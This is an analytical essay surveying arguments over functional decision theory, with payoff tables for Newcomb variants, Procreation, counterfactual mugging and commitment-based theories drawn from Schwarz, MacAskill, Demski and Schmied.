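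Every agent in this problem has already met Death, whichever decision theory she follows. Schwarz denies that CDT goes wrong in cases like this, but he can't explain CDT agents' losses by saying they faced a worse problem than other agents did.

### What "more utility" could mean

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to measure success in different ways:

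- by the utility that agents get over a lifetime of following FDT, which he thinks is the commonest meaning;
- by the average an agent would get if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly;
- by utility "in expectation", without saying from what point;
- by how well the agent does in possible worlds other than her own.

The second measure is ambiguous, as the table above suggests. FDT agents win the transparent Newcomb problem if each repetition begins with a new forecast, but CDT agents win if each begins with a full box. Demski removes the ambiguity in the third measure by specifying the decision problem's prior, but this amounts to choosing the early starting point.

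For the lifetime measure, MacAskill quotes a passage suggesting that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. He answers that it depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. If a long-dead predictor had filled opaque boxes, and MacAskill knew what was in them but she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT and took both. And if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT.

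The gene example doesn't work because, as a commenter points out, the daughter's decision theory doesn't affect whether she has the gene. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar mistake when he says that EDT agents would be healthier on average in the smoking lesion problem because fewer of them smoke. Unless the lesion also affects which theory people adopt, 1,000 EDT agents will get as many cancers as 1,000 FDT agents.

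MacAskill also points out that nobody could apply FDT, CDT or EDT to every decision, because working out the expected value of every available act would take years. The best procedure for a human is therefore a set of rough rules. This is a good reason to doubt that adopting FDT would maximise anyone's lifetime utility, but it applies equally to CDT and EDT.

### The engineer's choice

Schwarz makes the lifetime measure more definite by asking which decision rule an engineer should give an agent if she wants it to score the most utility over its life. This question takes into account how an agent's dispositions affect the problems it meets, which Schwarz agrees is sensible. But the answer need not be FDT. In an environment where someone offers FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents great ones, the engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

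She can also change what the agent wants. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose the engineer makes Twinky care about her clone's sentence as much as her own, so that she counts the total years served:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
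|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 | 10 |
| Twinky confesses | 10 | 10 |

Silence is now never worse and sometimes better, so Twinky stays silent even if she follows CDT. Similarly, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying will refuse a blackmailer.

Some of FDT's defenders object that changing the agent's preferences replaces the problem instead of solving it, and that each case needs its own change, such as altruism for the prisoner or vengefulness for the blackmail victim. They are right that CDT still does badly for agents with the original preferences. Judged by those preferences, a proud CDT agent who refuses blackmail also loses as much as an FDT agent when the blackmailer makes a mistake.

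But the engineer only wants an agent that does well, and she is free to choose its preferences. Schwarz says that for a world like ours he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks almost never comes up. He allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives by following FDT.

Simulation is one way to investigate the engineer's question. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) made agents who follow FDT compete against followers of other theories, and argued that FDT also performs well in classical game theory problems. Such a simulation can show which theory does well in a particular environment, but the result depends on the opponents and games the programmer includes.

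Demski offers a reason to favour FDT that doesn't depend on FDT's own measure of success. He argues that if CDT agents could choose a decision procedure for problems they will face later, they would choose FDT over CDT for many of the problems in the 2017 paper, for the same reason they would bind themselves to one-box before the forecast. EDT agents would also switch, whereas FDT agents would keep FDT. This is a good answer to the charge that every theory wins only by its own standard. But it applies only to forecasts that haven't been made yet. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, a CDT agent has no reason to adopt a procedure that one-boxes.

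### Procreation

In the cases so far, FDT agents do well if we count everyone the predictor may meet. In Schwarz's Procreation case, they do worse even by that measure. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows having one would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born.

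Suppose a miserable life is worth 20 to him, a happy childless life 100, and never existing 0. Suppose also a 95% chance that his father did what FDT recommends.

| His choice | Existence taken as known | Existence left open |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 20 | 0.95 × 20 = 19 |
| Refrain | 100 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |

If he uses the updating variant of FDT, he takes his own existence as given and, like a CDT agent, does not have the child. If he uses the non-updating variant or the updateless formulation, then with these utilities he has the child whenever the chance that his father followed FDT's recommendation is above about 83%.

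MacDermott and colleagues treat the versions of FDT with and without updating as separate theories, and it matters here which one the father followed. If he followed the updating version, he would have known that he existed and would have refrained too, so his son would exist only because he made a mistake. The case is a problem for FDT only if the father did not update.

The defenders' main reply is that the comparison is rigged. The father follows FDT whatever theory his son follows, so only an FDT son's existence depends on the function he is now using to choose. They propose an amended case, Procreation*, in which the father follows whatever theory the son does. The averages in the two cases are:

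| | FDT sons | CDT sons |
|---|---|---|
| Procreation, all possible sons | 19 | 95 |
| Procreation, living sons | 20 | 100 |
| Procreation*, all possible sons | 19 | 5 |
| Procreation*, living sons | 20 | 100 |

In the original case, CDT sons do better than FDT sons among both possible and living sons. In the amended case, CDT fathers usually refrain, so only 5% of possible CDT sons are ever born. FDT sons then do better among possible sons and CDT sons do better among living ones, the same pattern as in the transparent Newcomb problem. One commenter on the amended case objects that the son making the choice already knows he exists.

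One defender overstates things by saying that the original case punishes FDT agents specifically for following FDT. Nobody checks which theory the son follows, and any son who has no children will be happy. The CDT sons do well because they benefit from their fathers' willingness to have children without making the same sacrifice themselves.

The original case is closer to a game that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote, in which someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, so the FDT agent always loses. They suggest comparing how she does with how a CDT agent does when he has to act differently from a copy of himself, although they don't know how to make this kind of adjustment in general. Procreation* makes a similar adjustment.

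The amendment therefore changes the case. It shows that a family of FDT agents does better, counting members never born, than a family of CDT agents, but Schwarz was asking about one son with an FDT father. If his engineer were designing that son and had no influence over the father, she would build a CDT agent and expect 95 instead of 19. Schwarz objects that an FDT agent considering an act supposes that FDT in general recommends it, when the engineer controls only one agent's disposition.

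The defenders also describe a reversed case, in which the father follows CDT. They say that FDT sons would then live happily and CDT sons would almost never be born. But a CDT father would refrain from having children whatever theory his son was going to follow. Sons of both kinds would be equally unlikely to exist and equally happy if they did, so neither theory does better.

A better objection appears in the comments on Schwarz's post. If the father faced exactly the same choice, he too believed that his own father had faced it, and so on back through the generations. In any finite line, the first man to face the choice had a father who did not, so at least one man was wrong about his father. Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim only for problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate, which might exclude this one. Schwarz's reply that his cases involve chance doesn't remove the regress.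 However, he said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and a reasonable belief can be false.

### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem. If a predictor rewarded only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, "alphabetical decision theory" would do best. They claim that FDT appears superior in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that dilemma.

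Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take only box B, whatever their reasons. A problem that paid people for following EDT, or for what they would do in some other problem, would be unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares say they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem that FDT loses, but they admit they have no formal definition of fairness.

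MacAskill considers the argument that FDT agents do better in fair problems weak, because its proponents can neither define the class of fair problems nor say why it matters. He also says that calling FDT superior in the classic cases begs the question, because causal decision theorists think two-boxing gets more expected utility. A problem is supposed to be fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does, and Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often outperform FDT. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

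Bentham's Bulldog supports the point with a case in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. He argues that this is unfair in exactly the same way as Newcomb's problem. But the cases differ, because nothing an agent does with the box in his case affects what she gets, while anyone who would predictably one-box in Newcomb's problem gets the million, including a causal decision theorist who makes an exception to her theory.

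However, this distinction is narrower than it looks. Suppose a predictor forecasts that someone will two-box solely because it has learned that she follows CDT. It treats CDT agents the same way as a mind reader who refuses to pay followers of CDT. The two would differ only in how they treated a CDT agent who one-boxed, which no consistent CDT agent does.

Demski agrees that the 2017 paper "dropped the ball" on fairness. He suggests defining fairness through single-player game trees, which he also uses to analyse Bomb. A tree doesn't show which theory the player uses to choose moves, so it can't represent a problem that penalises agents just for using a particular theory.

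In such a game, an updateless agent's strategy has an expected payoff at least as high as any other's, given the tree's probabilities. But this is true by definition, and it won't persuade a critic who calculates expected payoffs from a later point in the tree. Demski also acknowledges that these games leave out problems with several players or with uncertainty about logic.

In a tree for Procreation, the father's choice must be either a chance event or a move by the player. If it is a chance event that produces a son 95% of the time, refraining is worth 95 and having a child is worth 19, so even an updateless son refrains. If it is the player's own move, having a child is worth 19 and refraining is worth 5. Schwarz's comparison treats the father's choice as the player's own move when the son follows FDT and as a chance event when he follows CDT, which no single tree can do. Demski's definition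 therefore excludes the comparison without referring to either theory, but it doesn't establish that the son should regard his father's choice as his own move.

### Do the unfair problems cancel out?

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), an online reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends the restriction to fair problems by appealing to symmetry. It sets four conditions:

1. The agent gets to make decisions.
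2. Predictors can simulate her perfectly.
3. She knows everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations of her there might be.
4. Predictors respond only to what she would do, and have no access to her decision theory.

The post applies these conditions to a case it calls Newcomb's Revenge, based on the example from Bentham's Bulldog. A being called Omicron offers the agent $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 if she would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent who would have taken only one box gets $1,000, while a CDT agent gets $1,001,000. The post argues that this breaks the third condition, because the simulated agent wrongly believes she is in the ordinary Newcomb problem. If she knew only Omicron was simulating her, she would take both boxes, and the real FDT agent would get $1,001,000 too.

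Once deception is allowed, someone can just as easily invent Newcomb's Apology, in which the extra million goes to those who would one-box. Problems that reward a theory by name also come in pairs:

| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
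| A million for following CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| A million for following FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The post proposes giving each problem a weight and adding up the weighted scores. If the two problems in each pair have equal weight, they cancel out, leaving FDT ahead by $999,000 times the weight of Newcomb's problem.

Reversing the predictor's rule in Newcomb's problem doesn't cancel FDT's lead. If the predictor fills box B only when it expects the agent to take both boxes, an FDT agent takes both and ties with the CDT agent at $1,001,000. One commenter makes the general point that FDT agents start two-boxing when one-boxing is obviously a bad decision.

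The equal weights are harder to justify. CDT would win if the weight of Newcomb's Revenge exceeded that of Newcomb's Apology by more than 0.999 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. Both problems are easy to invent, but that doesn't show that an agent is equally likely to meet them. Schwarz's engineer would want to know which predictors her agent would face.

The third condition also makes it hard to say what FDT recommends in any one problem. In the comments, a defender of the post imagines a small Newcomb problem with stakes of $1 and $1,000, and a version of Newcomb's Revenge with stakes of $1 million and $1 billion that depends on the agent's choice in the small one. If both problems are possible and an FDT agent cares about them equally, she two-boxes in the small one to protect her chance at the billion. Her answer to Newcomb's problem therefore depends on which other problems are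 possible and how likely they are. Another commenter doubts that AI systems could safely assume their priors about those problems are accurate.

A further comment argues that CDT and FDT agents act alike under the four conditions. As in Bomb, a CDT agent may think that she is the simulation. Suppose she gives this an even chance and cares about her real counterpart. One-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box if she is simulated and costs her $1,000 if she is real, so its expected advantage is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. She therefore one-boxes, and FDT agents no longer end up better off than she does. They could still do better than CDT agents when predictors work in some other way, but the second condition describes predictors who simulate.

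*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also makes the practical argument that people constantly reveal what rules they follow and that others respond, as when an employer hires only someone she expects not to slack off. One commenter answers that a human driver deciding whether to rescue Parfit's hitchhiker would read his face and his beliefs about what he will do, rather than run his decision function, so on a strict reading an FDT agent in the city would have no reason to pay. Another suggests that people can probably predict fairly well how another human would carry out FDT. Being an FDT agent could save the hitchhiker's life if the driver's judgement depends on his reasoning, but if it depends only on his expression, he is no more likely to be rescued than a CDT agent with the same face.

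## Whether the updateless version is about acts or about commitments

FDT's critics mostly accept that an agent would do well to commit herself to the updateless policy before anyone forecasts her choice. They deny that this gives her a reason to follow the policy if she never made the commitment. For Parfit's hitchhiker, the inference they reject runs as follows:

1. Before the driver judged her, the best commitment open to the agent was to pay on reaching the city.
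2. A rational agent does, without a commitment, whatever it was best to commit to.
3. Therefore she should pay now, although she is already in the city and never bound herself.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument to defend one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem. CDT and EDT agents would both commit to one-boxing if they knew about the problem in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if this commitment is rational, so is predictably behaving as though one had made it. They add that an FDT agent doesn't need the foresight, and often money, that binding oneself requires.

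Suppose a lawyer charges the hitchhiker $500 for an enforceable promise to pay the driver. She loses $11,490 on average if she would pay the driver only when bound by a contract, $10,990 if she would pay without one, and $990,000 if she would refuse to pay. Being willing to pay without a contract saves her $500, but this shows only that it is better to be such a person, which the critics also accept.

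Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument from precommitment gets its force from their claim that FDT agents obtain more utility. The argument therefore gives little independent support to their side of the dispute over how to count utility. The second step nearly restates prior-optimality, since it requires the agent to judge her present act by the value of a plan assessed earlier.

### Separate verdicts on acts and dispositions

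In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard an act must meet to be right, from a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose. In chess, success means checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises and being kind than by trying to calculate the consequences of every act.

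MacAskill reads most of the claims about FDT agents' success as claims about which decision procedure is best to have. On this reading, FDT is not a rival to CDT and EDT, which are criteria for acts. Levinstein and Soares reject the reading in a note to *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They write that FDT, like CDT and EDT, is a theory of which acts an agent should perform, not which algorithm she should have. An FDT agent imagines changes to her algorithm only to evaluate her acts. FDT's defenders therefore can't answer Bomb by saying that the theory only ranks dispositions.

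MacAskill's own proposal is global CDT, which applies CDT to anything one can evaluate, including acts, characters, motives and sets of rules. The right one of each is the one that would cause the best results. If the other player in a prisoner's dilemma would use the money badly, as MacAskill assumes, defecting may be the right act. The right sort of person to be may still be a cooperator, for instance if other people can recognize cooperators and offer them more chances to cooperate.

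He says the same about the hitchhiker. In the city, refusing to pay is the right act, even though being someone who would pay is the right disposition. These verdicts are consistent because one concerns an act and the other a disposition.

Parfit called this sort of combination rational irrationality. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not. MacAskill accepts such verdicts but dislikes the label, because it suggests that the same act is both rational and irrational.

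Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar distinction between how to program an AI and what it is rational to do. He grants that something like FDT may describe the dispositions one would want to have, but says its defenders need an argument that beneficial dispositions and rational ones are the same. Pointing out that people who refuse blackmail end up richer assumes this instead of showing it.

The chess comparison makes global CDT look more natural than it is. Chess players need rules of thumb because they can't calculate far enough ahead. A player who could calculate that far would choose her moves by the standard itself and win more often. The hitchhiker, by contrast, has no trouble calculating, and she is left in the desert because she would apply CDT once she reached the city.

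Parfit's robbery is a closer parallel. If the hitchhiker consults global CDT in the city, she learns that paying is the wrong act. She can have the right disposition only if something stops her acting on that verdict, as the drug does for the man with the safe. MacAskill suggests that a good character can do this, since someone who keeps promises without analysing the consequences of each one does more good. This view is consistent, but it means that an agent who always follows CDT's advice about acts can't also follow its advice about what sort of person to be.

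### Would one want to be a one-boxer?

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of his one-boxing undergraduates were evidential decision theorists. Many agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where an EDT agent takes both. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to put in the million.

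Schwarz grants this if the agent knows about the problem before the forecast. She should then bind herself, if she can. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that ideally rational agents need a capacity for binding, which would also help them with certain puzzles about infinity, and Schwarz has some sympathy with them. But he describes binding as turning one's later self into an automaton, so the bound agent takes one box without deciding to. On this view a rational agent may end up one-boxing, but nobody can rationally decide to. Because binding removes the decision, it can't show how an agent who still has to decide should choose.

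In the standard version of the problem, the agent gets no advance notice, but she could still bind herself now in case she ever meets such a predictor. Schwarz doubts that she should, so he questions the claim about which commitment is best as well as the inference from it. In his case Newcomb's Revenge, the million goes to people who would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A commitment to one-box costs her about as much there as it gains her in Newcomb's problem, so it makes her better off on average only if she is more likely to meet Newcomb's problem. Schwarz considers both cases far-fetched and sees no way to tell which is more likely without knowing more about the world.

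A commenter replied that everyday life is full of situations like Newcomb's problem. People constantly offer trust to those they expect not to abuse it, whereas few would reward someone for being the sort of person who would abuse it. This is a good reason to think that a commitment to be trustworthy usually benefits the person who makes it. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, which gives them reason to be trustworthy under CDT too.

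### Whether a theory should recommend itself

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse itself. CDT does not endorse its own use, because a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future dilemmas. They report that the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory endorses.

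They believe that FDT endorses itself in fair problems. When Fiona is holding the blackmail letter, she doesn't want to switch to CDT temporarily, until the danger has passed, because she thinks blackmailers would target her more often if her function did that. However, the formula in their paper doesn't always endorse itself. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* shows that it fails to do so in the guard and inmate game. Choosing whole policies fixes this failure.

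Self-endorsement is weak evidence that a theory is correct. The rule "take the first option, and never change this rule" endorses itself. A theory can also endorse itself at one time and not at another. The CDT agent in Bomb knows that nobody will ever predict her again, so she has no reason to want a different procedure. An FDT agent in her position also keeps FDT, but only because she still judges procedures by her prior. Each theory therefore endorses itself in this case by its own standard.

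CDT agents also would not quite turn themselves into FDT agents. *Son of CDT*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, describes the agent that a CDT agent would write if she expected it to face Newcomb's problem. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite herself today. One predictor scanned her yesterday and has already either filled a box or left it empty. Another will scan her tomorrow. Both are right 99% of the time, and yesterday's predictor took into account that she would rewrite herself.

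| Agent | Yesterday's predictor | Tomorrow's predictor | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent who never rewrites herself | Takes both: $11,000 | Takes both: $11,000 | $22,000 |
| The successor she would write today | Takes both: $11,000 | Takes one: $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT agent from the start | Takes one: $990,000 | Takes one: $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

Rewriting herself can cause tomorrow's predictor to fill the box, so she writes a successor that takes only one box tomorrow. The rewrite can't change what yesterday's predictor did, and whether that predictor's box is full or empty, a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. By her own standard, she would lose that $1,000 by turning herself into an FDT agent, which would take only one box in both cases.

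She cares whether rewriting herself can causally influence the forecast, and the date is only a rough guide to that. If tomorrow's predictor used an old copy of her program and never learned of the change, her successor would take both boxes there too. The successor would also defect against a twin copied from her yesterday, even if the twin had rewritten itself in the same way.

The argument from self-modification therefore supports FDT only when the predictor has not yet made its forecast. In Bomb, and in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already made the forecast when the agent first hears about it.

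### Plans that the agent expects to undo

Defenders also argue that an agent who predictably abandons her plans does worse as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that being fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent but requires a few dozen trips to the gym, and that skipping a session is worth $1,000. They say that Carl, their CDT agent, will never go, because he thinks going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to get his future selves to go.

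This is less damaging to CDT than it looks. Suppose there are 36 sessions and Carl must attend them all to get the $1,000,000. If he has attended 35, attending the last one costs him $1,000 and gets him $1,000,000, so he goes. Knowing this, he also goes to the 35th, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier session. He stays at home only if he expects to skip later sessions whatever he does today. Distrusting his later self in this way loses him money, but CDT doesn't require it.

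The philosopher Arif Ahmed has a stronger example, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. Ahmed considers the principle that you should not make a sequence of choices if you know in advance that it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative, and he argues that CDT violates it in a case called Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

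| What she does | If the forecast was "one box" | If the forecast was "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, bets it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Takes one box, bets it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Takes both boxes, bets it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Takes both boxes, bets it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose a CDT agent starts out thinking that the forecast was probably "both boxes". Her best plan is to take one box and bet that the forecast was wrong, which guarantees her $75. But she knows that once she has taken one box, she will be almost certain that the predictor foresaw it, so she will bet that the forecast was right. On her present probabilities, taking one box and then making that bet is worth less than $25. She therefore takes both boxes, bets that the forecast was right, and gets $25.

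She can't explain this loss by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people, because $75 is more than $25 whichever forecast the predictor made. A causal decision theorist can still say that each choice was the best available when she made it, and that she would have benefited from being able to bind herself. But the case doesn't support updateless choice over updating, because an EDT agent, who updates, takes one box, bets that the forecast was right, and almost always gets $125.

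### Older theories of commitment

Before FDT, philosophers had defended versions of the step from the best commitment to the rational act. Levinstein and Soares say that David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn proposed related ideas.

Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he limited this claim. An agent should carry out a plan only if doing so still leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Applied to the cases in the FDT debate, with reliable predictors, his test gives an unusual set of answers:

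| Case | Result of following the plan now | Likely result had she never adopted it | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Loses $1,000 | Loses $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | Gets $1,000,000 | Gets $1,000 | Take only box B |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | Loses $100 | Loses nothing | Refuse |
| Bomb | Burns to death | Loses $100 | Take Right |

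This combination should appeal to anyone who wants to leave the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb and avoid burning in Bomb. Neither the updating variant of FDT nor the updateless formulation allows both. But an agent who applies the test can't deter blackmailers, because she will give up her plan to refuse as soon as a letter arrives. Under the test, the man who woke from the deep sleep should also cut off his leg, since he would probably still be asleep if he had not been willing to. And critics such as Schwarz would reject the combination for the same reason they reject FDT, because the hitchhiker still pays when she has nothing left to gain.

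Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory is close to Gauthier's original view. As Schwarz describes this family of theories, an agent chooses the acts that agents who do well are disposed to perform. In his earlier review of FDT, Schwarz suggested a change that would bring FDT closer to these theories. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, instead of supposing that a mathematical function has a different output. Such agents could exist, so she wouldn't need logical counterfactuals to describe this possibility.

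Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do. Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, calls it FDT's closest academic relative and thinks the two recommend the same acts if they use the same account of counterfactuals. Edward McClennen's resolute choice, another theory on Schmied's list, is also about acts. McClennen holds that following through on a plan is rational even when doing so has become harmful.

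Spohn, who argues that causal decision theorists should one-box, is harder to classify. Schwarz takes him to endorse binding oneself in advance, whereas Levinstein and Soares call his theory a very non-standard version of CDT. Schmied thinks the theory concerns counterfactuals and has nothing to do with whether an agent should set aside what she has observed. If Schmied is right, Spohn supports functional decision theory's answer to Newcomb's problem but not its answer to Bomb.

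### A commitment that nobody made

An obvious objection to all these theories is that the agent in the story made no commitment. Refusing to pay Omega would cost her $1,000 if she had signed Nesov's contract before the coin toss, but she didn't sign it, so refusing costs her nothing. We don't usually hold people to agreements they would have made. If your neighbour would have sold you his bicycle for $50 last month, but you never asked, you can't demand it at that price today.

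Defenders can answer that the driver in the desert cares about whether the hitchhiker will pay, not whether she has signed a contract. A contract helps her only by ensuring that she will pay, so if she would pay without one, she gets the same ride. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point when they say that, for practical purposes, the action itself is what matters.

The answer explains why an unbound payer does as well as a bound one, but it doesn't give her a reason to pay once she is in the city and the driver has already made his decision. To supply one, a defender has to say that she should still care how well her policy does when judged by the prior. But if she should, she has a reason to pay whether or not she ever thought about commitments, just as an updateless agent pays Omega without imagining that it had committed to do so. The rejoinder therefore works against anyone who treats an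 imaginary commitment as binding, but not against prior-optimality. Thinking about commitments can help an agent find the updateless policy, but it doesn't justify following it.

### Renaming the subject

Schmied proposes that people who find FDT absurd should think of it as "commitment theory", a separate subject from decision theory. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational. He invites the reader to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can get you out of bed even if you don't feel like it in the morning.

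In Schmied's retelling of Bomb, the agent weeps, spends an hour reflecting on her life, and then takes Left. She doesn't think it will do her any good, but she can't bring herself to betray her past self. Schmied says in a footnote that this isn't his preferred account. He thinks it fails because nobody can avoid metaphysical questions about which possibilities are real, and he thinks the usual LessWrong view is closer to the truth.

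He claims two advantages over global CDT. His proposal has a single principle, to act as you would have precommitted to acting, whereas MacAskill gives separate verdicts on acts, rules and characters. It also covers situations that nobody anticipated. Once an agent knows that Omega's deterministic coin landed tails, global CDT gives no weight to heads when assessing her dispositions, so it doesn't favour being someone who pays.

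Wei Dai objected in the comments that Schmied was giving up the word "rational" to make the theory more palatable. Dai thinks the meaning of that word matters more than winning people over. He hopes for an account on which we should always do what is rational, and until such an account is ruled out, he doesn't want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational. Schmied answered that it can help to start a conversation with smaller claims, and that rationality might have two facets. Dai worried that this would leave people with a more fragmented concept of rationality in the long run.

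Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but that doesn't settle what she has committed to. One commenter asked whether he had just committed himself to saying $9 in a $10 ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split the money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Demanding $9 works well against someone who will foresee the demand and accept $1, but it earns nothing against someone who has already committed to refusing anything below $5. Newcomb's Revenge raises the same difficulty, since the best commitment depends on who will be making predictions.

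How the commitment changes a person is also unclear. If it turns her into an automaton, she makes no decision in front of the bomb, as Schwarz says of binding. If it gives her a strong preference for loyalty to her past self, CDT may also recommend Left, because taking Right would make her miserable. Schmied's description mostly fits the second case, since his agent says she would hate herself for taking Right. The commitment doesn't show in either case that Left is the correct choice for someone who wants only to stay alive and keep her $100.

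Schmied says that commitment theory and FDT recommend the same acts in practice. They can differ for someone who makes the commitment too late. Suppose a woman first hears of it when she is already looking at the bomb. The predictor is long dead, so by CDT's standard she would gain nothing by committing now, and she has no earlier commitment to honour. Under commitment theory she should therefore take Right, but under FDT with an updateless prior she should take Left.

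Schmied answers that such cases hardly arise for humans, because nobody has modelled us closely enough to tell whether we would make the great commitment or adopt FDT. This is probably true, but it also means that few people will ever benefit from committing to one-box against a predictor of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that computer programs are easier to copy and predict than people, so an old forecast could matter more for programs.

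Part of the dispute is verbal. Schmied quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the gap between the two camps comes from different ideas of what decision theory is for. MacAskill and a defender of FDT could agree that it is better to be a hitchhiker who pays, and that once she reaches the city she will be $1,000 richer if she refuses to pay. They would then be arguing only about which of these facts the word "rational" describes.

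But suppose the woman in front of the bomb asks MacAskill and an updateless adviser what to do, and nobody uses the word "rational". She has made no commitment, feels no loyalty to her past self, and knows everything they know. MacAskill tells her to take Right, and the updateless adviser tells her to take Left. They disagree about which act she should choose, and renaming the subject doesn't change that.

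## How far back the prior should go

The updateless adviser judges the woman's choice by probabilities from before she saw the bomb. But "before" covers her whole life up to that point, and her beliefs kept changing. Updateless choice gives definite advice only once someone specifies which beliefs to start from.

### Three places to start

Suppose Omega tossed a fair coin in 1950, thirty years before the agent was born. At ten, she reads in a museum that the coin landed tails. At thirty, she adopts an updateless decision theory. At forty, she meets Omega, who explains that the toss decided a counterfactual mugging and asks her for the usual $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay on tails.

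If she starts from a probability h that the coin landed heads, paying is worth h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, which is positive when h is above about 1%.

| Starting point | Probability of heads | Value of paying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs at thirty, when she adopts the theory | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |
| Her earliest beliefs, if she thought coins were fair | 50% | $4,950 | Pay |
| Her earliest beliefs, if her brother had told her old coins nearly always land tails | 0.5% | −$49.50 | Refuse |
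| An idealised prior that includes the rules of the game but not the result | 50% | $4,950 | Pay |

The date of the toss makes no difference. If she had never visited the museum, she would still have thought heads and tails equally likely at thirty, and her beliefs at that age would have supported paying.

Each starting point has a drawback. If she uses her beliefs at thirty, her answer depends on a childhood trip to the museum, even though someone who missed the trip now has the same evidence. If she uses her earliest beliefs, she is bound by whatever her brother told her. The idealised prior avoids both problems, but she never held it.

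She can't reach the idealised prior by going back to what she knew earlier, either. Omega told her the rules after she knew the result, so she never knew the rules without knowing the result. She has to remove the result and keep the rules, and the theory doesn't specify which facts to remove. If she also forgets which being she met, she again has to allow for the possibility that it was No-mega, which can reverse the advice.

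A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, who worked at MIRI and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, says FDT agents should do well from the "natural" starting point, not from every one. That starting point is usually easy to find in a thought experiment, because the author states the odds. The commenter concedes that going from considering only what is downstream of you to considering everything still needs a better justification.

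Demski observes that Bayesians already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are partly subjective. But the choice of prior matters more for an updateless agent. Suppose one person initially gives heads a probability of 50% and another gives it 0.5%, and both then learn that the coin landed tails. If they update, both refuse to pay. If they don't, the first pays and the second refuses, and no further evidence about the coin will make them agree.

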